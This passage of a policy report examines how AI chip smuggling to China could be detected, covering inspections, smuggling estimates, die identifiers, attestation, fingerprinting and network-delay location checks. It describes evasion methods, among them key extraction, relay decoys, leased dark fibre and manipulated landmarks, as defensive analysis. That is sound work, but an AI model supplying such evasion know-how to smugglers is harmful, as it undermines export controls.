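| Checks the lease and the power supply | Whether the site could run the servers | Whether the servers are there |
| Counts boxes or racks | Whether the right number of objects is present | Whether they contain working chips |
| Compares labels with the invoice | Whether the paperwork is consistent | Whether the labels belong to that hardware |
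| Starts a server and reads its chips' electronic identifiers | Whether particular chips are there that day | Whether they will still be there next month |
| Reads contracts and usage records | Whom the operator says it serves | Whether that customer is acting for someone else |

The replica servers in the Super Micro case could pass a count and a label check, but they couldn't have started up. An inspector who asked to see a few randomly chosen servers run would have had a good chance of exposing the scheme. Such a test takes longer than looking around a warehouse, and the servers need power and cooling, so BIS might have to require the owner to install them first.

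Advance notice and long gaps between visits both make deception easier. A long gap gave the Malaysian shell company time to send its chips on to China. Inspectors could return without much warning, but the region has one officer, so return visits would mean fewer first visits elsewhere.

A company's refusal to be inspected can itself be a warning sign. Megaspeed's staff gave Nvidia reason for suspicion when they resisted an examination of their systems, although a cloud company may also have contracts that require it to protect customers' data. BIS can act against a company for obstructing checks without first finding the missing goods. In a 2024 rule in the Federal Register, it added six companies in China, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates to the Entity List because they had repeatedly been evasive during end-use checks or given false or incomplete information.

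### How many chips are smuggled

The most widely cited estimate comes from the same CNAS report, which put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of about 140,000. Nobody had a direct count, so the estimate had to combine reports of individual deals with judgements about how many deals remain hidden. Those judgements account for most of the uncertainty. The same set of reported deals would imply a total ten times larger if reporters hear of one deal in thirty rather than one in three.

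The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that spring. The figure is based on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals, and it is a minimum because it includes only sales for which the newspaper found evidence. At $50,000 per chip, including a share of the server's price, $1 billion would buy about 20,000 chips in three months, or 80,000 a year if sales continued at that rate.

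The Super Micro indictment suggests that the real figure was higher. Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of servers went to China in late April and May 2025, within the same three months. The total was therefore at least $1.5 billion, unless the newspaper's reporters had already counted those sales, in which case a single customer accounted for half of what they found. The alleged sales would also have supplied about 10,000 chips in a few weeks, as many as the low end of the CNAS range for all of 2024.

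In a November 2026 statement, the Commerce and Justice departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars" worth of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. These figures reflect the cases prosecutors were able to bring, so they aren't an estimate of how much smuggling occurs. They may double if prosecutors hire more staff, even if smuggling declines.

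Megaspeed's $4.6 billion in imports should not be counted in any of these totals yet. At $50,000 per chip, that is about 92,000 chips, but the figure is evidence only that they arrived in Southeast Asia. Some or all of them may still be there. If Chinese companies rented them over a network, they gained computing power without any chips being smuggled.

### Why the cases don't give a failure rate

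The known cases can't establish what share of customers pass screening and then divert their chips, because nobody knows how many such customers remain undiscovered. Suppose investigators have found three front companies among a supplier's buyers. The total would be six if they find half of all fronts, but thirty if they find a tenth.

The cases are also not a random sample, because prosecutors need evidence that a US court will accept and, preferably, a defendant they can arrest. They also have more reason to pursue a $2.5 billion customer than fifty small ones. Smuggling may typically involve front companies that buy a few servers at a time, pay promptly and never ask for support, even if no indictment describes one.

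Suppliers also rarely publish how many customers they check or how many they refuse. When Super Micro or Nvidia turns a buyer away, there is no court case, so most of the successes of screening go unseen. Some refusals may only delay the buyer, who can try another reseller under a new name.

Even with complete records, the failure rate of screening would depend on what counts as a failure and whether it is measured by customers or revenue. If a server maker had 400 customers and Company-1 was the only front among them, screening would have failed for 0.25 percent of customers but about 5 percent of revenue. Screening may not have failed there at all, since the compliance team had put shipments on hold before its colleagues allegedly intervened. It is just as hard to say whether Nvidia's block on Megaspeed succeeded or came too late, because Nvidia's visitors could not find out whether the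 chips were still in the data centres in June 2025.

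## Identifying each die

To check that a warehouse still holds the chips on an invoice, an inspector has to tell apart chips of the same model. Counting boxes isn't enough, as the replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest. Manufacturers already give most dies their own numbers, mainly to find out why some fail. An investigator can use the number to find a chip's production record, but nobody has to update that record when the chip changes hands.

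### How a factory marks a die

The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering describes the usual steps. A laser scribes an ID, typically 18 characters long, on the wafer. After the circuits are complete, a machine tests each die while it is still part of the wafer. The machine also writes an electronic chip ID (ECID) into a small memory on the die that can be written only once. The ECID contains the production lot, the wafer number and the die's x and y position on the wafer.

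For example, an ECID might stand for lot 48213, wafer 5, column 12, row 3. Two dies can't share this combination unless the factory reuses lot numbers.

The memory often consists of fuses, tiny metal links that an electric current breaks permanently. An intact link stores a 0 and a broken one stores a 1. Someone who later gained control of the fuses could break more of them but couldn't repair any. They could change the recorded wafer number from 5 (0101 in binary) to 7 (0111), but not to 4 (0100). They could also break all the fuses and leave the die without a usable ID. A manufacturer can catch partial changes by adding a check code.

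Engineers use the ECID to connect data from different stages of production. A machine testing the finished chip can read its ECID and retrieve the results from the wafer test. If many failed chips come from the same part of the wafer, engineers know where to look for the cause. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to keep accurate records until they sell the chip. After that, they need the records mainly for warranty claims.

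### From the wafer to the server

After a saw cuts the wafer into dies, the wafer's ID no longer helps identify them, but each die keeps its ECID. The factory can also track a die by its location, because its machines record each die's position on the wafer and where they put it next.

The packaging company mounts the die on a substrate, a small base that carries a square code of 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 dots. Cameras scan this code at each step. The company scribes another code on the outside of the package at the end and links it to the substrate code in its database. A chip with several dies needs an entry for each. Nvidia's B200, for instance, has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM, so a complete record would have ten entries, eight of them for parts from memory makers.

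The package then goes onto a circuit board with its own serial number, and the finished server has another. To trace a server back to a wafer, an investigator has to connect the server to its boards, each board to a package, and each package to its dies. The records of these connections usually belong to different companies.

A die can become hard to trace at several points. The foundry may split some wafers from their lot for rework. The packaging company may use a database that isn't linked to the foundry's. In a working server, a cooler covers the code on the package, so an inspector may see only the number on the board or the case. If a technician replaces a faulty GPU without updating the server's record, the record will still list the chip that went back for repair. A smuggler can also take the GPUs out and sell them separately. Invoices often give only the model and quantity, so even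 an honest reseller may not know which chips went to which customer.

### Four ways to identify a chip

| Identity | Who can read or check it | Power needed | How easily someone can copy or remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number or code | Anyone who can see it, though a cooler or case may cover it | No | Easy to copy, scratch off or cover |
| Electronic chip ID | Someone with the right commands and access to the test pins, or to software that reports the ID | Yes | The number is easy to copy; changing it on the die is hard, but corrupting it is easier |
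| Fingerprint from manufacturing variation | Someone who can run the measurement and has an earlier one to compare | Usually | Hard to reproduce in another chip; ageing or heat may change it |
| Cryptographic key | Nobody should be able to read the key, but anyone with the maker's certificate can check a signature | Yes | Hard to extract, but a copy works as well as the original |

An inspector can read an ECID without opening the package. Nacicankaya's Substack post *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* explains that a standard adapter can connect to four or five test pins on the circuit board. The inspector needs access to the server, and the chip has to work. Manufacturers often lock the test pins on finished products to keep attackers out, so the inspector may need the chip designer's help.

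To change an ECID to a number they chose, an attacker would have to expose the die, usually with acid, and rebuild its fuses with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material at a microscopic scale. Laboratories might then find traces of the acid, although nacicankaya found no published work demonstrating this for tampered chips.

But a smuggler doesn't need to alter the chip if the inspector relies on software to read its ECID. Anyone who has seen an ECID can program another device to send it. An ECID is therefore useful when an inspector has the chip in hand, and much less so when the reply comes over a network from a computer the suspect controls.

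### An attestation exchange

Attestation solves this problem with a private key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key and publishes or certifies the matching public key. The chip can sign a message with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, which doesn't reveal the private one.

Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a GPU in a Malaysian data centre is the one on its list. The exchange typically works like this:

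1. The regulator's computer sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip computes a short digest of its firmware and security settings. Almost any change to them would produce a different digest.
3. The chip puts the random number and the digest into a report and signs it with its private key.
4. The server sends back the report, the signature and the chip's certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches for the public key.
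5. The regulator's computer checks that the certificate is genuine and that the manufacturer hasn't revoked it.
6. It checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the report contains the number it sent. An old reply would contain a different number.
7. It compares the digest with the manufacturer's values for approved firmware and looks up the chip's identity on the list.

If every check succeeds, the regulator knows that something that has the chip's private key produced the reply after the regulator sent the number. It still doesn't know who owns the chip. Unless it also times the reply, it doesn't know where the chip is either, since a server in Malaysia could pass the number to a GPU in China and return the GPU's reply.

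Someone with physical access to the chip might also steal the key, a weakness that CNAS noted in commercial versions of this technology. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest that an attacker could extract an Nvidia chip's key with a focused ion beam or a laser microscope and leave a decoy in the data centre to answer in the chip's place. The research they cite shows such attacks on other hardware, not on an Nvidia GPU. The attack would also have to leave the GPU working, because a smuggler wants to use the real chip elsewhere.

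### Fingerprints that nobody programs

Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical peculiarities. Even two dies from the same wafer differ slightly, because no factory can make billions of identical transistors. A circuit that turns these differences into an identifier is a physically unclonable function (PUF).

The best-known kind uses SRAM, the fast memory found in most digital chips. When the power comes on, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time because of small differences between their transistors. The pattern across 256 or 1,024 bytes can serve as a fingerprint. A few cells are unpredictable, so the chip needs error correction to get the same result each time. It can then use the result as a cryptographic key instead of storing one in fuses.

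Some existing GPUs have usable patterns, although they were not designed for this purpose. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, found such patterns in the shared memory of Nvidia GPUs, but not in several other components they tested. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) showed that a website could help identify a visitor's computer by measuring small speed differences between parts of its GPU.

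Differences in speed can distinguish chips of the same model. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two L40 GPUs by measuring how long each processing block took to fetch data from the chip's cache. The averages were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the patterns across the blocks differed. After correction for the averages, the differences had a standard deviation of 12.4 cycles, about 2,000 times the measurement noise. A classifier told the two GPUs apart every time.

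Two GPUs are too few to show that every L40 is unique. Part of the pattern comes from which blocks the manufacturer has switched off. An L40 uses 142 of the 144 blocks on its die, which allows at most 10,296 combinations, so identifying each of 100,000 chips would also require the differences in speed.

Other measurements identify only the GPU model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small differences in how GPU models round calculations. All GPUs of one model round the same way, so this method could expose someone who substitutes a cheaper model, but not someone who swaps one H200 for another.

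### The H200 experiment

Tee and Happel tested their method on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through the cloud provider Vast.ai. In each round of their program, one thread in each of the GPU's processing blocks adds 1 to a shared counter and records the value it found there. The order in which the threads reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the recorded values from many rounds make up the fingerprint.

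If a chip's fingerprint never changed, an owner could save it, move the chip and send the saved copy at the next check. The program therefore starts from a number called a seed, which determines which threads race and how long each waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint from the same chip. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many secret seeds before selling the chip, and the inspector would use each seed only once.

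The main test used two seeds and ten runs per seed on each GPU, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, Tee and Happel treated eight runs as the manufacturer's record and the other two as a later check. They then looked for the recorded fingerprint that was closest to the new one:

| Method | Correct identifications | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
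| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

A single run identified the wrong GPU about once in 80 attempts. Two runs produced no errors, but the confidence interval allows an error rate of up to 1.5 percent. At that rate, a check of 100,000 chips would give 1,500 wrong results.

The test was also easier than a real inspection because it only involved finding the closest match among 24 known GPUs, one of which was always the right answer. An inspector who suspects a swap has to decide whether a chip matches its record at all, since the substitute may not be on any list. That requires a limit on how much a fingerprint may vary. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from one GPU were generally much closer to each other than to those from other GPUs, but occasionally varied widely. A limit loose enough to avoid false alarms might therefore accept the wrong chip.

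Tee and Happel acknowledge that they still need to test the method on more GPUs, over longer periods, at different temperatures, and after the chips have been moved or turned off and on again. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that a different fingerprint, also a pattern of delays, barely changed while two newer Nvidia GPUs were under heavy load. These results came from single runs, so they don't show what happens after a year of use.

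Nobody has yet made a serious attempt to forge the H200 fingerprints. An attacker might build a model of the chip that predicts its replies, or make the fingerprinting program run faster to gain time for a relay. Tee and Happel suggest keeping several such programs in reserve, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones can't be sure which will come next.

The need for fresh seeds also adds to the manufacturer's work. A daily check for five years would use 1,825 seeds. At eight runs of 2.9 seconds per seed, the manufacturer would spend almost 12 hours fingerprinting each chip before selling it. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours. For now, fingerprints look more useful as a backup to attestation keys than as a replacement.

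### Whether TSMC has a record of every AI die

All of these methods need a list of genuine chips to compare against. Nacicankaya argues that TSMC must already have one for all the AI chips it has made, and calls it a "golden record".

Good evidence supports part of this claim. According to Semiconductor Engineering, digital dies typically contain an electronic chip ID (ECID), and packaging companies routinely track individual units. The IEEE 1149.1-2013 standard for test pins defines a common way to read such an ID. TSMC must also keep records of the wafers it ships, because customers pay for them.

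The rest is inference. The standard describes how to read an ECID if a chip has one, but doesn't make the ID compulsory or require a foundry to keep a list. Nacicankaya cites no TSMC document, and in one place says the company has the record "in all likelihood". A separate company may test the wafers for the designer, in which case the designer might have the complete list of ECIDs and TSMC only the wafer records. It is also unclear how long TSMC keeps data on individual dies.

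Even so, TSMC could probably reconstruct much of the list. If it knows how the ECID encodes lots, wafers and positions, it can work out every possible ID in an order. For the Sophgo order, that could be 2.9 million IDs or more. But without test results, the list would include defective dies, and investigators might spend time looking for chips that never left the factory. The list would also omit chips from other foundries, such as the dies that SMIC makes for Huawei.

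Nacicankaya's main proposal is to protect the record from tampering. An employee who worked with smugglers might delete the entries for diverted chips. To guard against this, TSMC would compute a digest of each entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until only one remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree. TSMC would publish the final digest but not the entries. If anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the recalculated digest would not match the published one.

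Publishing the digest would be cheap and would reveal very little about TSMC's business. But it would protect the record only against changes made after publication, and couldn't expose an entry that was false or missing from the start.

Even a perfect production record would cover only the start of a chip's history. If investigators found an H200 in Shanghai and read its ECID, TSMC and Nvidia could perhaps trace it to a server maker, but not necessarily to later buyers.

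### Chips from Russian weapons

Investigators have faced this problem with ordinary chips in weapons they recovered in Ukraine. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons, photographs each component and sends the component's markings to its manufacturer. The manufacturer has 28 days to reply, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Industry cooperation in arms supply tracing*.

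Most of CAR's requests had received no answer by early 2024. *Testimony before the United States Senate*, by CAR's Damien Spleeters (2024), reports more than 350 responses to more than 1,000 requests. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, by CAR and Hayes (2025), reports that CAR had sent over 1,500 requests and documented more than 12,000 components by April 2025.

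CAR doesn't appear to have published how often manufacturers could name the first buyer of a component, or any later one. The best evidence about individual companies comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024), which examined four American chipmakers:

| Company | Trace requests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | At least 23 | Replied in three to four months with the manufacture date and, where available, the shipment date, distributor and intended end user |
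| Intel | Total unknown | Sent 31 replies after 1 to 14 months; one referred investigators to its public list of distributors |
| Analog Devices | 20 | Had not engaged with the requests by March 2024 |
| Texas Instruments | Over 100 | Had answered none by 18 July 2024 |

These differences reflect willingness as well as ability. AMD's replies show that a chipmaker can sometimes name both the distributor and the intended end user, but the subcommittee doesn't say how many replies included both. AMD told senators that it had answered every request except those where someone had covered or scratched out the markings, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Chipmakers Say They’re Improving Their Ability to Review Products* (2024). It was also trying to get access to those parts to examine and perhaps test them. If a damaged chip still works, testing might let AMD read an electronic ID even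 if the printed one is gone.

A manufacturer's cooperation can help investigators trace a component past its first buyer, but not always to its end user. In 2024, CAR found two components from the same European company in the navigation systems of North Korean missiles. The company had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong. CAR then identified three wholesalers in China as the reported customers, one of which had taken part in trade shows with North Korea since at least 2009. CAR couldn't document how the components got from the wholesalers to the missile factory.

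CAR's older figures suggest that many traces don't get that far. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* reports that CAR sent 3,087 requests about all kinds of weapons and related goods from 2015 to 2019 and received 1,238 replies. Most replies gave it something to investigate further, and 26 percent of those led to a request to another company or authority along the chain. That is at most about 320 replies, or one for every ten requests. Some other replies contained everything CAR had asked for, so the overall success rate was higher. In 30 percent of attempted traces, CAR couldn't get the records because they had been destroyed or discarded, or for another reason, such as the closure of the company that held them.

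AI chips should be easier to trace than most of these components. Manufacturers sell cheap chips by the million, often without individual serial numbers, and chips from one batch may go to many customers. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars and has few possible first buyers. But a better mark on the chip doesn't solve the problem of resale. Spleeters said that manufacturers knew little about where their chips went beyond one or two layers of distribution, and recommended that they require distributors to report their sales.

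Incomplete traces can still be useful when investigators combine them. CAR and Hayes report that hundreds of supply chains for different components led back to a handful of large distributors. A government could watch those distributors closely even if it never learned the route of each chip.

### What a registry of owners would have to add

A registry would start with the production record and add an entry each time a chip changed hands. Each entry would need the chip's ID, the seller, the buyer, the date and the address where the buyer intends to keep the chip. Nacicankaya cites a 2019 proposal by Zhang and Guin in which every company along the chain signs the chip's ECID together with a record of the transfer. If the buyer also signed, neither side could invent a sale, and the next buyer could check that the seller was the last registered owner.

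A central registry would also prevent some of the failures CAR encountered, because the records would survive when a distributor closed or threw away its files. Companies would want limits on who could read it, since it would reveal their customers to competitors. Some manufacturers have asked CAR not to name their distributors publicly.

Signatures can't reveal a sale that nobody registers. If a shell company in Malaysia sends its chips to China, it can remain their registered owner. The registry would therefore need regular proof that each owner still has its chips. Inspectors could check a random sample. If 100 of 1,000 registered chips were missing, an inspector who asked to read the IDs of 30 chosen at random would have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip. Attestation could replace some of these visits, provided the regulator could detect a relay.

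The registry would also need rules for repairs and scrap. Otherwise an owner could report a working GPU as broken and sell it. A repair company could confirm that it had received the chip, and a recycler could read its ID before destroying it. If a manufacturer moved a die to a new package or board, it would have to link the old and new serial numbers.

Operators may lease their servers or keep them in someone else's building, so the registry would have to list at least each chip's legal owner and the company in physical control of it. An inspector needs to know which company has physical control to find the chip. Like sales records, the registry would leave out customers who rent computing time, unless operators also had to report them.

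Finally, owners would need a reason to register. A designer could refuse warranty repairs or software updates for a chip whose owner wasn't registered, although a smuggler might manage without them. Governments could make it illegal to sell an unregistered chip, but they would have trouble enforcing this against a buyer in China. They would have more power over the last registered owner, who would have to explain why a chip was missing.

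## Tests of location checks by signal delay

A trusted computer can gather some of the proof that a registry of owners needs by timing a chip's signed reply over the internet. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. CNAS raised the idea for AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* in January 2024. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the method in more detail that April in *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

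### How a delay limits the distance

The check is a timed version of the attestation exchange described earlier. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the challenge and measures how long the chip's signed reply takes.

Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to cover the distance between the landmark and the chip twice, so:

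greatest possible distance (km) = ½ × round-trip time (ms) × 200

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The outward and return signals may take different cables, but their combined path is at least twice the straight-line distance.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore is used to check whether someone has moved a chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A reply from Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip that signed it isn't in Shenzhen. Ruling out all of China would require a stricter limit, because the island of Hainan is only about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. The landmark could accept only replies that take less than about 19 milliseconds.

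Timing also exposes the kind of relay described earlier, because forwarding the challenge from Singapore to Shenzhen and returning the reply adds at least 26 milliseconds. But this works only if the GPU itself signs every timed challenge. GPUs usually leave network traffic to an ordinary processor (CPU) in the same server. If the CPU could create the signed messages, it could answer from Singapore while the GPU was somewhere else. A proposal with no named author, which has the same title as IAPS's paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends that the CPU only pass on messages the GPU has signed.

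The time the chip takes to sign also adds to the distance inferred from the delay. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the delay measured for a chip in the same building as the landmark is consistent with the chip being 500 kilometres away. Subtracting those 5 milliseconds is safe only if it is certain that nobody can make the chip sign faster.

Each landmark's reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. This narrows the area a good deal if the landmarks surround the chip. If they are all far away on the same side, the circles overlap so much that an extra landmark adds little.

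### Why a slow reply proves little

A short signal delay proves that a chip is near. A long delay is inconclusive, because a slow network can delay the signal even when the chip is next door.

IAPS illustrates this with real delays between data centres and a hypothetical chip that a Japanese company has bought. The nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, its signal takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so it can be at most 933 kilometres from Osaka. This rules out China. North Korea is within that range, but IAPS thinks a chip there would be very unlikely to answer so quickly because the country's connections are poor.

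If the company sells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way delay rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the limit to 4,848 kilometres. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka. The landmark can no longer rule out China, but it can't rule out Tokyo either. A Japanese owner with a bad connection could get the same result.

Some delays are too long to narrow down a location. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Both delays give a maximum distance of about 35,000 kilometres, but no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart.

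Detours explain part of the delay. In another of IAPS's examples, data from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. That detour would add about 35 milliseconds to a round trip if the reply came back the same way. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group and a company that sells location checks, also mentions congestion and the equipment inside data centres as causes of delay.

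A landmark can reduce the effect of congestion by sending perhaps 20 challenges and using the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. Repetition doesn't help with a detour, because every challenge takes the same long route, so honest owners might fail the check repeatedly. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post that tries out the method, also identifies frequent false alarms as a problem.

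A large number of false alarms may be less troublesome than it seems, because the chips in one data centre share its internet connection. If 10,000 of them fail the check, the failures might have a single cause. An inspector could visit the site once, confirm that the chips were there, and ask for a landmark server nearby. Later checks could then be compared with a known delay, and a sudden change would be a reason to investigate again.

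### The H100 demonstration

Researchers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a successful prototype of a "rudimentary version", which is probably the same test. Neither account says who ran the test, how many chips and servers it used, or how large the errors were.

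The test is therefore evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange with ordinary cloud servers. This means a government might save money by renting landmarks instead of building them. The test doesn't show how accurately the method can locate an H100, or whether it would work if the owner tried to cheat.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have drawn stronger conclusions from the test. CAIS Action Fund's campaign page, *The Chip Security Act*, cites working H100 prototypes as proof that the technology is feasible, and *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) makes much the same argument. Industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it required such checks. The test has no published error figures, so it does little to answer their request.

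Nvidia has since developed its own software that infers a chip's location from network delay, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

### Measurements on rented GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the 2026 preprint that tested a fingerprint based on delays inside the chip, also reports field measurements of location. The researchers rented GPUs and compared network delays with the sites the rental companies had declared. For two of the GPUs, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices (probes) that volunteers host at known locations.

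| Rented machine | Landmarks that gave a result | Location result | False sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 server | 169 | Within 44 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 server | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |
| Server in Sofia | 30 of 48 tried | Smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 10, with the true site accepted |

The preprint gives the Sofia result as 9 of 11, but its list of 11 places includes Sofia itself. The test failed to reject one false site, Reykjavik.

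The results differ mainly because the nearest landmark was closer in some tests than in others. The round trip between the B200 server and its nearest probe took 0.79 milliseconds, which put the server within 79 kilometres of that probe. The V100 could only be placed within 298 kilometres of its nearest useful probe. In the Sofia test, the rented server sent the signals itself, to landmarks that were mostly distant or slow to answer.

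These tests were easier than a real export check. The false sites in the Sofia test included Sydney, Buenos Aires and Tokyo, which are much farther from Sofia than the sites a regulator would usually need to rule out. Nobody was trying to hide the servers. The researchers also relied on the rental companies' word for the servers' true locations.

The timed replies also didn't come from the GPUs. For the B200, the probes measured the delay to an open network port on the server, and the researchers combined the results with the GPU's fingerprint in one digest. According to the preprint, this defeats relays, because a substitute GPU would have the wrong fingerprint. But the digest shows only that nobody changed the records afterwards. A computer at the declared site could have answered the probes while a GPU in another country produced the fingerprint.

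Timing the fingerprint would be difficult. One set of measurements across the whole B200 took about 2.5 seconds. If that time varied by 0.1 percent, the uncertainty would be 2.5 milliseconds, or 250 kilometres. A signature from the chip's own key is better suited because it should take much less time.

Other accuracy figures come from research on locating ordinary computers. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method, and cites one study with a median error below 10 kilometres using many well-placed landmarks. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites a median error below 100 kilometres in Europe with 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States with 450. CAIS Action Fund gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 kilometres) without a source. The B200 result is consistent with that figure, but the V100 error was more than three times as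 large.

Half of all estimates are less accurate than the median, and the median does not measure how inaccurate the worst ones are. Europe and the United States also have dense networks. Regulators would most need the checks in Southeast Asia, so a trial in Malaysian and Thai data centres would be more informative than another European one.

### Limits and estimates

Most of the accuracy figures are for estimates of where a computer probably is, which are easier to fool than the limit in the formula. To make an estimate, researchers first learn how delay relates to distance on real networks. *GeoFINDR* (2025) describes an early system that timed signals between landmarks and fitted a straight line to the results. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a later approach, in which a program starts with a guessed location and adjusts it until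 it fits the distances to all the landmarks as well as possible.

Suppose the landmarks are calibrated to the speed at which signals usually travel in a region, 60 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time, rather than the theoretical 100. A smuggler in Shenzhen leases a direct cable to Singapore and cuts the round trip to 26 milliseconds. The estimated distance from the Singapore landmark is then 26 × 60 = 1,560 kilometres, which is too short to reach China. Using the theoretical figure would give 2,600 kilometres, so Shenzhen would remain possible.

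This distinction helps settle a disagreement among the sources. ASF and GeoComply call it "physically impossible" to make a chip appear closer than it is, and Dorsey also writes that attackers can only add delay. IAPS warns that a smuggler could shorten delays with "dark fibre", spare optical cable that companies lease out. ASF and GeoComply are right about the strict limit, as long as signals can't travel faster than the formula assumes. IAPS's warning applies to estimates based on normal internet traffic.

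A large smuggling operation could afford to lease such a cable. IAPS very roughly estimates the price at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. Singapore and Shenzhen are about 1,600 miles apart, so the line would cost $160,000 to $2.4 million a month if that price also holds for undersea cable, which is uncertain. By comparison, the servers allegedly smuggled in the Super Micro case were worth $510 million.

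Attackers can also add delay selectively, making a chip seem to move away from some landmarks and towards others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which such attacks moved a computer's estimated location by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. According to *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019), attackers who both added and removed delay could place a computer within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen location. They could remove delay by manipulating ordinary network tests, which don't protect the timing. Requiring a signed reply to an unpredictable number prevents the simplest form of this manipulation, in which a computer replies before the request arrives.

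Adding delay doesn't help a smuggler pass a check with a strict time limit, because a chip that responds too slowly fails. Mulligan (2025), in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that a deliberate slowdown could produce a suspiciously large range of possible locations. That would be a reason to investigate, though the delays between Seoul and Shanghai show that a network can produce the same result without tampering.

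The strict limit is therefore the better choice for export controls, because a regulator only needs to know that a chip isn't in a forbidden country, not which street it is on. However, the strict limit causes more false alarms and requires more landmarks.

Even the strict limit assumes that signals travel through fibre, but radio and laser links through air or space can carry them faster, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. IAPS considers an attack using these links difficult, partly because the signal would lose time whenever it switched between fibre and another link. A cautious regulator could still use the higher speed in the formula. In the Osaka example, this would raise the limit for the Tokyo chip from 933 to about 1,400 kilometres, just far enough to include Shanghai. Japan would then need a landmark closer to Tokyo to rule out Shanghai. Based on limited experiments with real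 delays, IAPS expected that chips in their declared locations might fail this stricter version more than half the time.

### How many landmarks

A landmark can clear a chip only if the reply delay shows that the chip is closer to the landmark than the nearest forbidden place is. Chips in Brazil are easy to clear, because even a reply that takes 50 milliseconds rules out China and Russia. Chips near a border need much faster replies. Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao in China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within 6 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so the signal's round trip and the signature together could take no more than 1 millisecond.

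In 2024, IAPS estimated that several dozen landmark servers at most would be enough to monitor chip smuggling worldwide. It estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and that the whole scheme would cost under $1 million for several years. Transformer later attributed to IAPS an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, the same range that Avellar and Grunewald give.

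The newer estimate is many times higher, but still small compared with the value of the chips. At the earlier price of $50,000 per chip, $12.5 million would buy 250 of them. Choosing sites for the landmarks is harder than paying for them. One landmark in the same city as a large data centre may be more useful than ten in other countries, and each new data centre near a border may need another landmark.

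Location checks depend on trustworthy landmarks. A smuggler who controlled one could report a falsely short delay so that a distant chip passed the check. IAPS cites research in which controlling a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Even without an attack, one of the 169 probes in the B200 test reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because its owner had registered the wrong location. The researchers found it by comparing it with the others and removed it. ASF and GeoComply propose that landmarks regularly time signals to one another, which should expose any that is not at its registered location.

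### Satellites, internet addresses and trackers

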